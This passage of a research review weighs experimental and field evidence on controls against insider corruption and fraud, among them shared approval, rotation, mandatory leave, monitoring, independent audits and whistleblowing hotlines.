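Each official accepted about half the bribes (50% without the chat and 52% with it), but the two agreed more often with the chat. Without it, both accepted 25% of the bribes, the rate expected if each accepted half independently of the other. With it, both accepted 41%, both rejected 38%, and they disagreed on 21%.

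So in Horten's experiment, talking removed the disagreements that a veto relies on, without making individuals more corruptible. Shared approval may still have helped a little, because 41% is less than the 50% or so that a single official might have accepted, although Horten did not test officials who decided alone. Horten's result may differ from Schikora's because Horten re-matched the groups after every round, so no pair could build a lasting arrangement with a briber.

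This was a student's seminar paper, and its participants received snacks as a reward. Firms offered bribes less often when officials could chat (54% of the time, compared with 67%). Completed deals rose only from 17% to 22% of all opportunities for bribery, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Research on joint cheating suggests that talking does more than help people coordinate. Toennesen (2023) found that pairs who could communicate cheated more than pairs who could not, even when the experiment restricted their ability to coordinate. The increase in cheating was associated with a stronger feeling of working together. If so, forbidding approvers to discuss their votes won't be enough to prevent collusion while they can still talk about other things.

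A briber can also get round shared approval by learning more about the approvers. In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that requiring shared approval significantly reduced corruption because it made bribers less certain of success. When they added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept, the benefit disappeared. An approval rule may protect less once outsiders know what each approver wants.

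### A monitor with nothing to gain

The second official in these games shares in the bribe. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues tested a monitor who gets no share. Between 2020 and 2022 they ran a bribery game online with 2,506 participants in nine countries. In some games a monitor could report an attempted bribe, but would lose 5 points for doing so. A report had a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeded, the briber lost 20 points.

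A purely selfish monitor would never report a bribe, but the presence of a monitor still made people about 10 percentage points less likely to offer one. This effect seems to come entirely from what potential bribers expected. Those who believed the monitor would report them were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and once the analysis accounted for this belief, the monitor's presence had no further effect.

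This is reasonable given the game's payoffs. A briber who offers 10 points gains 5 if the official accepts and nobody reports it. A report reduces the briber's payoff by 10 points on average, so the bribe stops being worthwhile once the briber thinks a report is more likely than not. But bribers' beliefs were often wrong. They feared German monitors most, although American monitors reported most often. Deterrence depended on the monitor's reputation, which an organisation can lose or fail to earn regardless of what its monitors do.

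### Pooled results

*Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 randomised experiments on measures against corruption, 25 of them in laboratories. The systematic review, written for the Campbell Collaboration, covers pay rises, fines, audits, transparency and many other measures. On average, the measures reduced corruption, with a pooled effect of −0.074 (95% confidence interval −0.118 to −0.030) on a scale similar to a correlation coefficient.

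That is a small effect. If half the participants worked under a control and half of all participants were corrupt, an effect of this size would mean that about 46% were corrupt with the control and 54% without it. Abbink's result for rotation would be roughly −0.3 on the same scale. But the average leaves out a great deal, because 92% of the variation in the results comes from real differences between or within the experiments rather than from sampling error.

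Mugellini and colleagues conclude that control and deterrence, such as audits and penalties, work better than organisational and cultural reforms, which in their classification include staff rotation. But the difference is statistically significant only in the model they prefer (−0.113, *p* = 0.008), and is close to zero in another they report (0.003, *p* = 0.92). Their finding that combined measures work better than single ones holds in both models.

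The review is also a poor guide to the measures discussed here, because its 29 experiments include neither Abbink's test of rotation nor any of the tests of shared approval. The closest is an experiment in China by Abbink and Wu (2017). According to Mugellini and colleagues' summary, leniency for people who reported their own bribery had no significant effect on its own, but looked promising when combined with rotation.

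### From students to guards and spies

About 70% of the results in the review come from students. Mugellini and colleagues found no reliable difference between students and other participants, or between laboratory and field experiments, but they had only four field experiments and could have missed a large difference between the two settings. They also cite researchers who ran the same bribery experiment in a Canadian laboratory and in the field in Burkina Faso, and found that most effects had the same direction and a similar size in both. This is some reason to trust the direction of laboratory results on petty bribery.

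Applying these results to guards and engineers with access to something dangerous is a bigger step. The usual bribe in Schikora's game was worth 25 cents, and a corrupt favour cost the public 1.20 euros. People who ignore a harm of that size may still refuse to help steal nuclear material. Guards and engineers have also passed a selection process, and they risk prison and their careers, whereas Schikora's officials risked nothing and Abbink's risked an afternoon's earnings. These differences suggest that real approvers would resist corruption more than students do. Other differences suggest they would resist it less. Schikora's officials were anonymous strangers with a minute to type, while real approvers may know each other well and have all the time they need to persuade a colleague.

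The experiments therefore can't supply a failure rate for a real two-person rule, which would have to come from the records of actual approval systems. They show that two people who each hold a veto can be easier to corrupt than one person, even when the two have never met. Anyone who estimates a quorum's safety by multiplying its members' individual chances of corruption needs evidence that the members decide independently.

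How far the results carry over also depends on the insider's motive. A spy who sells secrets is in much the same position as the official in the game, because neither side can sue the other for breach of contract. Rotation might disrupt such a relationship while it is new. But after the first delivery, the foreign service can threaten to expose the spy, and this threat replaces the trust that bribery relies on in the game. People who act from conviction need no payment, so they don't need to trust a paymaster. The game does not represent employees whom an outsider has deceived.

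Schikora's pairs also had ten rounds to learn that corruption was profitable, whereas someone who wants to misuse an emergency override may need to succeed only once. A single attempt leaves less time to build trust, which should make collusion harder. It may also leave less corruption for a second decision-maker to prevent. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch tested single and repeated play with shared decisions on the briber's side, and found that sharing the decision reduced bribery only in repeated play.

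## Bank records on rotation and enforced absence

Banks keep records of who held each job and what happened to the money. Researchers can use these records to see what rotation does when a successor inherits the previous employee's files, which the laboratory games did not include, and what happens when an employee is suddenly absent.

### The two-week rule

In 1995 the FDIC wrote to US banks endorsing a vacation policy that keeps officers and employees away from their duties for an "uninterrupted period of no less than two weeks". Zavoina (2021), in *Vacations*, an article for the Oklahoma Bankers Association, quotes the letter and notes that it is guidance, not a requirement. If a bank does not follow it, examiners should encourage the bank's board to review its policy and exceptions every year. FDIC (2018) proposed retiring 374 of its 664 letters on risk management, but not this one.

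The Federal Reserve followed with guidance in December 1996, arguing that embezzlers usually have to be present and mentioning recent trading losses from illegal activity. It cited no study or figures, and its 2025 revision only removed references to reputational risk. California DBO's *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985) uses the same reasoning. In this letter, the state's bank regulator called two weeks' leave sound practice but conceded that no state law required it. The passages Zavoina quotes from the FDIC's letter contain no evidence either.

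For about 40 years the rule has rested on professional experience. That experience is some evidence for the rule, because bank examiners see a lot of embezzlement. But they see only the schemes that are discovered, and a scheme that can continue while the embezzler is away is less likely to be discovered.

The number of days also has no obvious basis. Oklahoma's administrative code requires absence, but for only five consecutive banking days, during which colleagues must do the absent person's work. According to Zavoina, many bankers consider five days enough to detect wrongdoing.

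### A three-year limit in Argentina

The evidence on rotation is much better. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied how loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina reported on their own borrowers. The figures here come from their earlier draft (2008), which covers 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms.

Each firm had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend it and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Grades 4 and 5 were for firms already in default, so officers used their judgement to choose between 1, 2 and 3. They had a reason to be generous, because a bad grade reflected badly on the officer who had recommended the loan.

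The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle a firm for more than three years. Hertzberg and colleagues used the timing of this rule rather than comparing firms that changed officers with firms that did not, which would have been misleading because the bank often moved a defaulting firm to a specialist. During an officer's first two and a half years with a firm, the chance of a handover in any month was below 5%. Once the officer had kept the firm into the 34th month, the chance of a handover within three months was 58%. The timing of that month depended only on when the officer had taken on the firm, and the officer could anticipate it.

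Firms' prospects also change, so the researchers matched each borrower to Argentina's public credit registry, which showed how other banks rated the same firm in the same month. They could then measure how much the officer's grade improved a forecast of default over the next year.

At the end of their first year with an officer, firms graded 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms graded 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. The difference had disappeared by the end of the second year, but it was 28 points by the end of the third, when a handover was imminent.

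The grades also became slightly harsher. In the year before the expected handover, the average grade worsened by 12% of a standard deviation relative to other banks' ratings, equivalent to downgrading about one firm in eight by one grade. A small number of downgrades could improve accuracy so much because officers had been rating some of the firms most likely to default as safe. The grades alone still predicted default only weakly, with a simple correlation that rose from 0.04 a year before the expected handover to 0.17 in the quarter when it was due.

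Officers whom the bank left in place improved as much before an expected handover as those it moved, so the threat of a successor was enough to produce the improvement. A second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history, showed no such pattern. A more serious worry is that the expected handovers fell between late 2000 and the end of 2001, when Argentina was heading towards default and any banker had reason to be gloomy. But other banks' ratings of the same firms should reflect that gloom too, and the analysis allows for monthly shocks to each industry.

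Better information seems to have affected lending. The bank's credit decisions followed the officers' grades more closely in the year before a handover, and its lending grew by at least 40% relative to what the same firms borrowed elsewhere. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that once officers identified the bad borrowers, the bank could lend more confidently to the rest.

### Why officers owned up

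When a loan officer reports a bad loan, the bank learns that the officer probably chose or managed the borrower badly, but also that they were alert enough to notice the trouble. If a successor reports the loan instead, the successor gets credit for noticing and none of the blame, while the predecessor looks bad both for their handling of the borrower and for missing the trouble.

A simplified version of the researchers' model, with invented numbers, shows how this changes the calculation. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Of the loans skilled officers make, 70% are good, compared with 30% for unskilled officers. When a loan goes bad, skilled officers notice 65% of the time and unskilled ones 35%. The bank assumes officers report whatever they notice.

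An officer who reports a bad loan lowers the bank's estimate of the chance that they are skilled from 50% to 44%. If they keep quiet and nobody else looks, the estimate rises to 52%, so the officer does better by hiding the problem. This changes if a successor takes over and has an even chance of noticing the loan. If the successor reports it, the estimate for the predecessor drops to 19%, and if the successor notices nothing, it rises to 59%. Hiding the problem then gives an average of 39%, lower than the 44% from reporting it.

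The bank's treatment of its officers fits this account. Hertzberg and colleagues could not see officers' pay, so they measured standing by the number of firms an officer managed. With the fullest set of controls, each firm that an officer downgraded in the six months before an expected handover was associated with a later portfolio about 14% smaller for that officer. Each firm that the successor downgraded in the six months after the handover was associated with a later portfolio about 28% smaller for the predecessor. Without those controls, the figures were about 10% and 37%. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months faced no detectable penalty.

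Officers behaved as if they understood this. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before an expected handover as in the six months after it. A bank that judged rotation only by what successors found would therefore miss most of its benefit.

The oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their reporting as a handover approached, and bad news seemed to harm their careers less. Rotation worked on people who were still building a reputation, so it would presumably have less effect on someone who is about to leave or who cares more about a cause than about promotion.

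As far as anyone knows, these officers were not stealing. An officer who admits to a bad loan loses some clients, whereas an embezzler who confesses may go to prison. An approaching handover should therefore make an embezzler stop stealing, leave the bank or hide the evidence better, and a fixed date gives them time to do it. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could rotate staff at random, because the threat of rotation is what changes behaviour and moving people is expensive. Random rotation would also suit fraud control better, and it might reduce the second-year slump in accuracy, when officers knew that a handover was still a long way off.

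### When a successor can't prove anything

A successor can expose only the problems that the records document. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation made lending worse at a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years.

The loans were one-year crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. An officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest, or had friends who would help in a bad year, and nobody could check that judgement afterwards. The whole loan was due at the end of the year, so there were no missed instalments to warn the bank early. If a farmer defaulted after a change of officer, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had failed to follow up.

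In practice, officers moved after 33 to 39 months, so a loan made in the 27th month or later was likely to fall due under another officer. From that month onwards, each month's loans defaulted more often than earlier ones. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than loans made earlier in the term. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

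Officers probably chose borrowers less carefully when they expected to be gone. Some officers stayed past their expected date, and the loans they had expected to pass on still did worse than their other loans. No newcomer took over those loans, so the difference can't be explained by newcomers needing time to learn or by farmers feeling no loyalty to them. Successors may also have put in less effort. Among loans that did change hands, the default rate rose with the length of time the new officer had been responsible, although Bhowal and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

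The bank's only hard information about returning customers was whether they had defaulted before. Near the end of their terms, officers became less likely to lend to previous defaulters. So an approaching move made officers more careful about what a successor could prove and less careful about everything else.

The best available answer is that rotation's disciplining effect outweighs its other effects when the work leaves evidence that a successor can find and managers can check. The contrast within the Indian bank supports this better than the contrast between India and Argentina, because researchers measured different things in the two countries. In Argentina, Hertzberg and colleagues measured the honesty of reports and found no change in default rates around the expected handover, while in India, Bhowal and colleagues measured defaults.

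The bank evidence is fairly encouraging for countering insider threats, because embezzlement usually leaves a trail in the accounts. It is less encouraging for jobs that consist of judgement, such as deciding whether to approve a request. Rotating approvers would do little to expose a corrupt decision unless each approver had to record reasons that the next could check.

### What an absence costs, and what it uncovers

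Replacing people also breaks relationships that may be valuable. In *Do Relationships Matter?*, Drexler and Schoar (2014) tracked clients of BancoEstado, Chile's largest lender to small businesses, when their loan officer was away or left for good. While an officer was absent, clients were about 20% less likely to get a new loan. Those in good standing were about 22% more likely to fall behind on payments, and those already behind were 18% more likely to default.

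The damage depended on why the officer had gone:

| Reason for absence | New loans to the officer's clients | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | 20% less likely | More clients fell behind |
| Maternity leave | Similar fall, mainly because fewer clients applied | More late payments and defaults |
| Resignation | No fall | More missed payments, but no more defaults |
| Dismissal | Largest fall | More late payments and defaults |

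Advance warning of an officer's departure helped. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice and had a professional reputation to protect, so they had time and reason to brief their replacements. Officers expecting a child seem to have arranged loans for clients before they left. A planned two-week leave should therefore cost a bank much less than an officer's sudden illness.

The handover briefing can weaken fraud control, though, because the departing employee can steer the stand-in away from the accounts that most need checking. The Federal Reserve wants the absence to allow independent monitoring of the employee's transactions, which is hard if the employee has told the stand-in what to ignore. A bank that keeps good client files can cut some of the briefing and lose little.

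The dismissals come closest to showing what a replacement uncovers. Defaults among the dismissed officers' clients were already rising in the month before the officers left. Their replacements turned down more applications, especially from the old officer's long-standing clients. The share of new loans going to borrowers already in default fell only after dismissals. Drexler and Schoar conclude that weak officers had been hiding bad decisions by renewing loans to old clients who could not repay.

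But the bank had presumably dismissed these officers because it already suspected something, so their replacements knew to look. When officers fell ill, the share of new loans going to defaulters did not drop. Either ordinary officers were doing little wrong, or stand-ins with no reason to suspect them missed it. The study can't rule out the second possibility, which would weaken the case for mandatory leave.

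### The evidence on mandatory leave

We found no study that isolates the effect of mandatory leave on fraud. The fraud examiners' survey can't separate the effect of leave from that of rotation, and Abbink's experiment involved no absences. The remaining evidence is the regulators' experience and individual cases.

Zavoina describes two frauds that were discovered because an employee was absent. In the first, a woman who had worked at a small bank for more than 20 years handled payments for car dealers' loans. She rarely took a day off, and auditors accepted her explanations because the accounts were tedious to check. During one of her vacations, a colleague filled in and found well over $100,000 that nobody could reconcile.

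In the second, prosecutors alleged that an employee of a New York bank had stolen about $1.7 million between 2008 and January 2021. The charges were still pending when Zavoina wrote. When customers repaid their loans, the employee allegedly kept the money and extended the due dates, so the bank believed customers still owed money they thought they had repaid. As the false due dates arrived, the employee allegedly created new fictitious loans to cover the old ones. Then illness forced the employee to take leave. The bank seized a customer's deposit to cover an overdue loan, and the customer replied that they had paid it off in 2019.

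Both cases support the regulators' reasoning about why an embezzler has to be present, but they are weaker evidence for compulsory leave. A leave rule did not lead to either discovery, since one absence was an unusual holiday and the other an illness. The person in the second case also allegedly controlled the due dates. Someone in that position could not plan for an illness, but if they knew their leave dates months ahead, they could make sure that no false loan came due in those two weeks.

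The cases also don't show how often a thief takes two weeks off and nobody discovers the theft. Zavoina's third example is a teller who stole $285,125 over about 12 years by walking out with a stack of $100 bills every few months. The account of how she was caught doesn't mention an absence.

Banks could test the two-week rule with records they already hold. Two weeks is about 4% of the year, so if absence exposes fraud, well over 4% of the embezzlements that banks discover should first come to notice while the culprit is on mandatory leave. A second test would compare banks under Oklahoma's five-day requirement with otherwise similar banks that enforce the full two weeks. Neither test would measure how many people the prospect of leave deters from stealing, but either would provide better evidence than regulators have offered since 1985.

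## Workplace trials of logging, monitoring and independent checking

The case for mandatory leave rests on experience and anecdote, but researchers have tested logging, monitoring and independent checking in real workplaces. The best of these studies took place in a hospital, five restaurant chains, Indian factories and Indonesian villages. In each, the researchers had their own measure of what people did, which didn't depend on a supervisor noticing it. Surveys of discovered fraud have no such measure.

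### A warning the same night

Hospital staff can open the records of patients they are not treating, and some look up people they know. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested whether a warning email would reduce such access. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened a record without permission. That night, 219 of them received an email saying the hospital had identified them as having opened a record with no known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, and later checks confirmed that every case was a real breach.

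By the end of July, four of the warned employees (2%) had intruded again, compared with 90 of the unwarned (40%), who did so 326 times in total. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few warned employees reoffended, but a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 98% for the reduction.

It is unclear whether the trial was randomised. Jiang and colleagues label it nonrandomised, yet they also write that the hospital selected the recipients at random. The registry entry, republished by the software company Veeva, calls the trial randomised. But the entry is in the past tense, so it dates from after the trial and can't confirm what the hospital had planned. If the selection was not random, the hospital might have warned the people least likely to reoffend, but that would explain a gap this large only if nearly all the habitual snoopers were in the unwarned group.

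There are two other reasons for caution. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for spotting improper access to patient records, and so had a commercial interest in the result. The article's statistical methods also include a sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which evidently belongs to a different study. The published counts are consistent with one another, though.

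A bigger limitation is the kind of misconduct the trial measured. Of the 326 repeat intrusions by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as the first. The typical offender was probably checking on one relative or colleague, and may not have considered it serious. Such a person learned from the email both that this was a violation and that somebody was checking, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two messages. It also provides little evidence on whether a warning stops staff from moving on to other patients, because even the unwarned group did that only 13 times.

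The system had already caught everyone in the trial once, so the trial provides no direct evidence about first offences. An employee who steals records to sell them already knows that this is forbidden, and might respond to a warning by borrowing a colleague's login. The warning also comes too late if the employee needs to see a record only once.

Even so, Jiang and colleagues measured behaviour, while much of the research on this subject measures intentions. In *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more inclined to say they would follow the privacy rules, but people who say this may still break them.

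### Software that spots theft in restaurants

Waiters who steal from restaurants are closer to the greedy insider that most controls are designed to stop. In one common trick, a customer pays cash for a drink, then the waiter uses the till to move the drink to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference. The technology company NCR sold Restaurant Guard, which searched till records for this and similar tricks and sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible.

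Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that adopted NCR's software for detecting suspicious transactions. NCR also ran the software on records from before each restaurant adopted it, so the researchers could see suspicious transactions that managers could not see at the time. Using the same detection method for both periods avoids the usual problem with counting discovered cases, which is that better detection raises the count.

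The restaurants adopted the software at different times, and the order apparently depended on the installation team's schedule rather than on which restaurants had the most theft. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change at restaurants that had just received the software with the change over the same weeks at those still waiting for it, which cancels out anything that affected all of them, such as a holiday season.

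| Weekly measure | Average per restaurant | Change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Theft flagged by the software | $108 | down $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | $43,697 | up $2,975 (7%) |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | up $927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | up 0.3 percentage points |

The software flagged only thefts too blatant for a server to explain away, so the true losses were probably much larger than $108. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, which suggests more than a brief reaction to something new, although not every restaurant had three months of data.

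Theft fell mostly because existing workers stole less, rather than because they were replaced. Pierce and colleagues found that flagged theft fell by five to six cents per hour worked when they compared each restaurant with itself over time, which captures changes in both behaviour and staff. The fall was nearly identical when they compared each worker with themselves, which excludes the effect of replacing people. The 2015 journal version, also called *Cleaning House*, likewise attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour.

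Few managers seem to have fired anyone. Training replacements is expensive, and there were too many thieves to replace, as the software found suspicious transactions from before its adoption for 4,034 of the 22,150 servers and bartenders (18%). Most managers appear instead to have told staff about the software, in a general announcement or in quiet conversations. Servers with a record of flagged theft became more likely to leave, but their departures did not cluster in the two weeks after a report, so they probably left by choice. Some may have gone to restaurants with weaker monitoring, in which case the software moved some of the theft elsewhere.

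Servers could also have switched to kinds of theft that the software didn't look for, such as taking food and drink from the stockroom. Pierce and colleagues had no data on that, so the 22% fall covers only some kinds of theft.

The rise in revenue is harder to interpret, and less reliable, than the fall in theft by existing staff. Revenue rose by more than 100 times as much as flagged theft fell, so either a great deal of theft had been hidden or something else was driving sales. Pierce and colleagues favour the explanation that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. But sales per server rose by only about $1 to $3 an hour. With 15 to 20 servers each working about 22 hours a week, that is roughly $350 to $1,200 per restaurant, well short of $2,975. Longer hours may account for much of the rest, since servers with no flagged thefts worked about two more hours a week after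 the software arrived. The restaurants also began receiving productivity rankings of their servers at the same time, but bartenders, who were not ranked, improved too, so the rankings are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

The restaurant managers wanted the theft to stop, but some checkers have an interest in letting violations continue. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

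Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

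Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked a sample of factories that were under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

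Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving roughly one reading in 20 false. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly where they didn't depend on the factory. As in the restaurants, the same people behaved differently when their circumstances changed.

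The factories also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports mattered because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

Because the new rules came as a package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A flat fee achieves little if the factory can add a bribe and nobody checks the readings, and checks are a weak incentive if an auditor's reputation for leniency still brings in customers. Weaker evidence suggests that checking and accuracy pay each mattered. Reported pollution jumped at factories under the new rules when accuracy pay began. And when the engineers started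 checking factories under the old rules, audit firms that had just been checked at those factories became more accurate there.

Gujarat is also an example of how rotation can fail. The Argentine loan officers became more honest as a handover approached because a successor could get credit for exposing them. Gujarat's three-year limit brought in new auditors too, but each one needed the factory's business as much as the last had, and so had little reason to expose anything.

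### Audits that officials knew were coming

Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) randomised government audits of road-building projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Before construction began, officials in some villages learned that their project was certain to be audited, while in the others the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from each road, and surveyors checked local prices and wages, to compare what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

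On average, about 24% of the spending was missing. Making audits certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, even though prosecutions were rare and the auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than proof of theft. But the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, which could seriously embarrass officials. Almost 20% of the money still went missing in the audited villages, and officials there gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps to make up for what they could no longer steal.

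Olken also tried inviting villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some places with anonymous comment forms, but on average this had little effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that these measures had reduced missing spending by eight to ten percentage points in villages where an audit was not guaranteed, and hardly at all where one was. Where people knew that auditors were coming, they attended and spoke up less. This finding comes from smaller groups within the sample, so it is less secure than Olken's main result. If it is right, adding an official checker can make everyone else less watchful, and several checks together may protect less than the sum of their separate effects.

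### When monitoring backfires

There is also evidence that monitoring makes people behave worse. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers then gave another 200 employees tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that surveillance weakens people's sense that their conduct is up to them.

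Larger reviews support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and volunteers. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, which ranges from loafing to humiliating colleagues, and −0.01 with performance. It was also associated with slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no gain in performance when employers monitored without an explicit purpose, and better worker attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

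A correlation of 0.09 is small, close in size to the average benefit that Mugellini and colleagues found for anti-corruption measures, but in the opposite direction. Some of it may be reverse causation, because employers with badly behaved staff have more reason to monitor them. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that the same objection applies to their survey.

It doesn't apply to their experiment, because the researchers decided who would believe they were under surveillance. Thiel and colleagues themselves give the best reply to that result. They accept that monitoring can deter theft by restaurant workers, and they distinguish general surveillance from targeted monitoring that leads to an immediate response to a specific kind of misconduct. The hospital's emails fit the targeted description well. Recording everything an employee does in case it proves useful is much closer to the general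 surveillance they think backfires.

How employers use the data seems to matter too. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. In the 2022 experiment, people under surveillance cheated less if the administrator had treated them with respect and paid them the promised reward.

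Openness about monitoring need not help thieves. The Gujarat auditors knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones or when. An employer can explain what it monitors and why while keeping the timing of checks secret. Secret timing may partly explain why surprise audits do well in the fraud examiners' surveys.

The studies in which monitoring backfired are still a reason for caution in places where a single betrayal could be disastrous. Both these studies and the trials in which monitoring worked mostly concern minor misconduct. A system that halves petty theft but leaves one engineer with a lasting grievance could do more harm than good at a nuclear site, where revenge is one of the motives security planners fear. None of the studies is large enough to detect such an effect.

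### Logs that somebody answers

The unwarned staff in the hospital trial are the best evidence that logging does little by itself. The system recorded and flagged intrusions by both groups, but only the warned staff got an email, which told them both that someone had noticed and that what they had done was a violation. Forty percent of the unwarned staff continued their intrusions.

A field experiment among telephone fundraisers suggests that believing someone is checking reduces cheating, apart from any effect of the checks themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that callers earned bonuses for the pledges they obtained, and the company deducted pledges it could not confirm. Cheating rose when the company told callers about fewer of these "bad calls" than usual, which made the monitoring seem weaker than it was. The callers were responding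 to their belief about the checks, as were the potential bribers in Alysandratos and colleagues' game. However, a substantial number of callers did not cheat more, so monitoring seems to restrain some people, while others would have been honest anyway.

The response to misconduct apparently doesn't have to be harsh. Hospital staff got an email, restaurant managers mostly just spoke to their servers, and Indonesian officials faced an awkward meeting. This fits criminologists' view that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. But an email works by changing what someone does next time, so when one unauthorised action could do lasting damage, somebody has to check the request before it takes effect, and a log can only support that check.

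Reviewers must also be free to report what they find. A log reviewer who works for the person under review is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors under the old system, and may learn to report no problems. NIST's rule that the people who administer access may not also administer the audit addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. The Gujarat trial supports going further and having someone outside the group under review assign the reviewer, pay them, and repeat a random sample of their work.

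## Records and experiments on reporting channels

Colleagues can notice things that logs do not record, such as a lie about where someone was last night. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the fraud examiners' 2026 survey. It is harder to find out whether a hotline or web form makes people more willing to speak up, because its records leave out everyone who kept quiet.

### What a busy hotline means

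*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less for them.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a post by Stubben and Welch on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives effect sizes from an earlier draft covering over 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. One standard deviation is a large difference, roughly the gap between an average company and one whose hotline is busier than those of five-sixths of the others. A much busier hotline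 is therefore associated with only slightly fewer lawsuits, although the difference in settlements is larger.

A count of reports can rise because wrongdoing has increased, as a manager might expect, or because staff are reporting a larger share of what goes wrong. It is therefore as ambiguous as a count of discovered thefts.

If reports simply tracked wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. A better objection is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. This has some support, because hotlines were used more at more profitable companies and less at those with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings. Stubben and Welch controlled for related characteristics, but they had no direct measure of how far staff trusted management, which could affect both reports and lawsuits. If hotlines settled problems that employees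 would otherwise have taken outside the company, fewer employees should also have gone to regulators at companies with more reports, but the earlier draft found no such link.

A busy hotline therefore seems to be a healthy sign, but this doesn't mean that promoting one would cut lawsuits by a predictable amount. To test whether it would, researchers would have to introduce or promote a hotline at randomly chosen workplaces. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a trial of this kind with a helpline for Bangladeshi garment workers, though it concerns their well-being rather than fraud.

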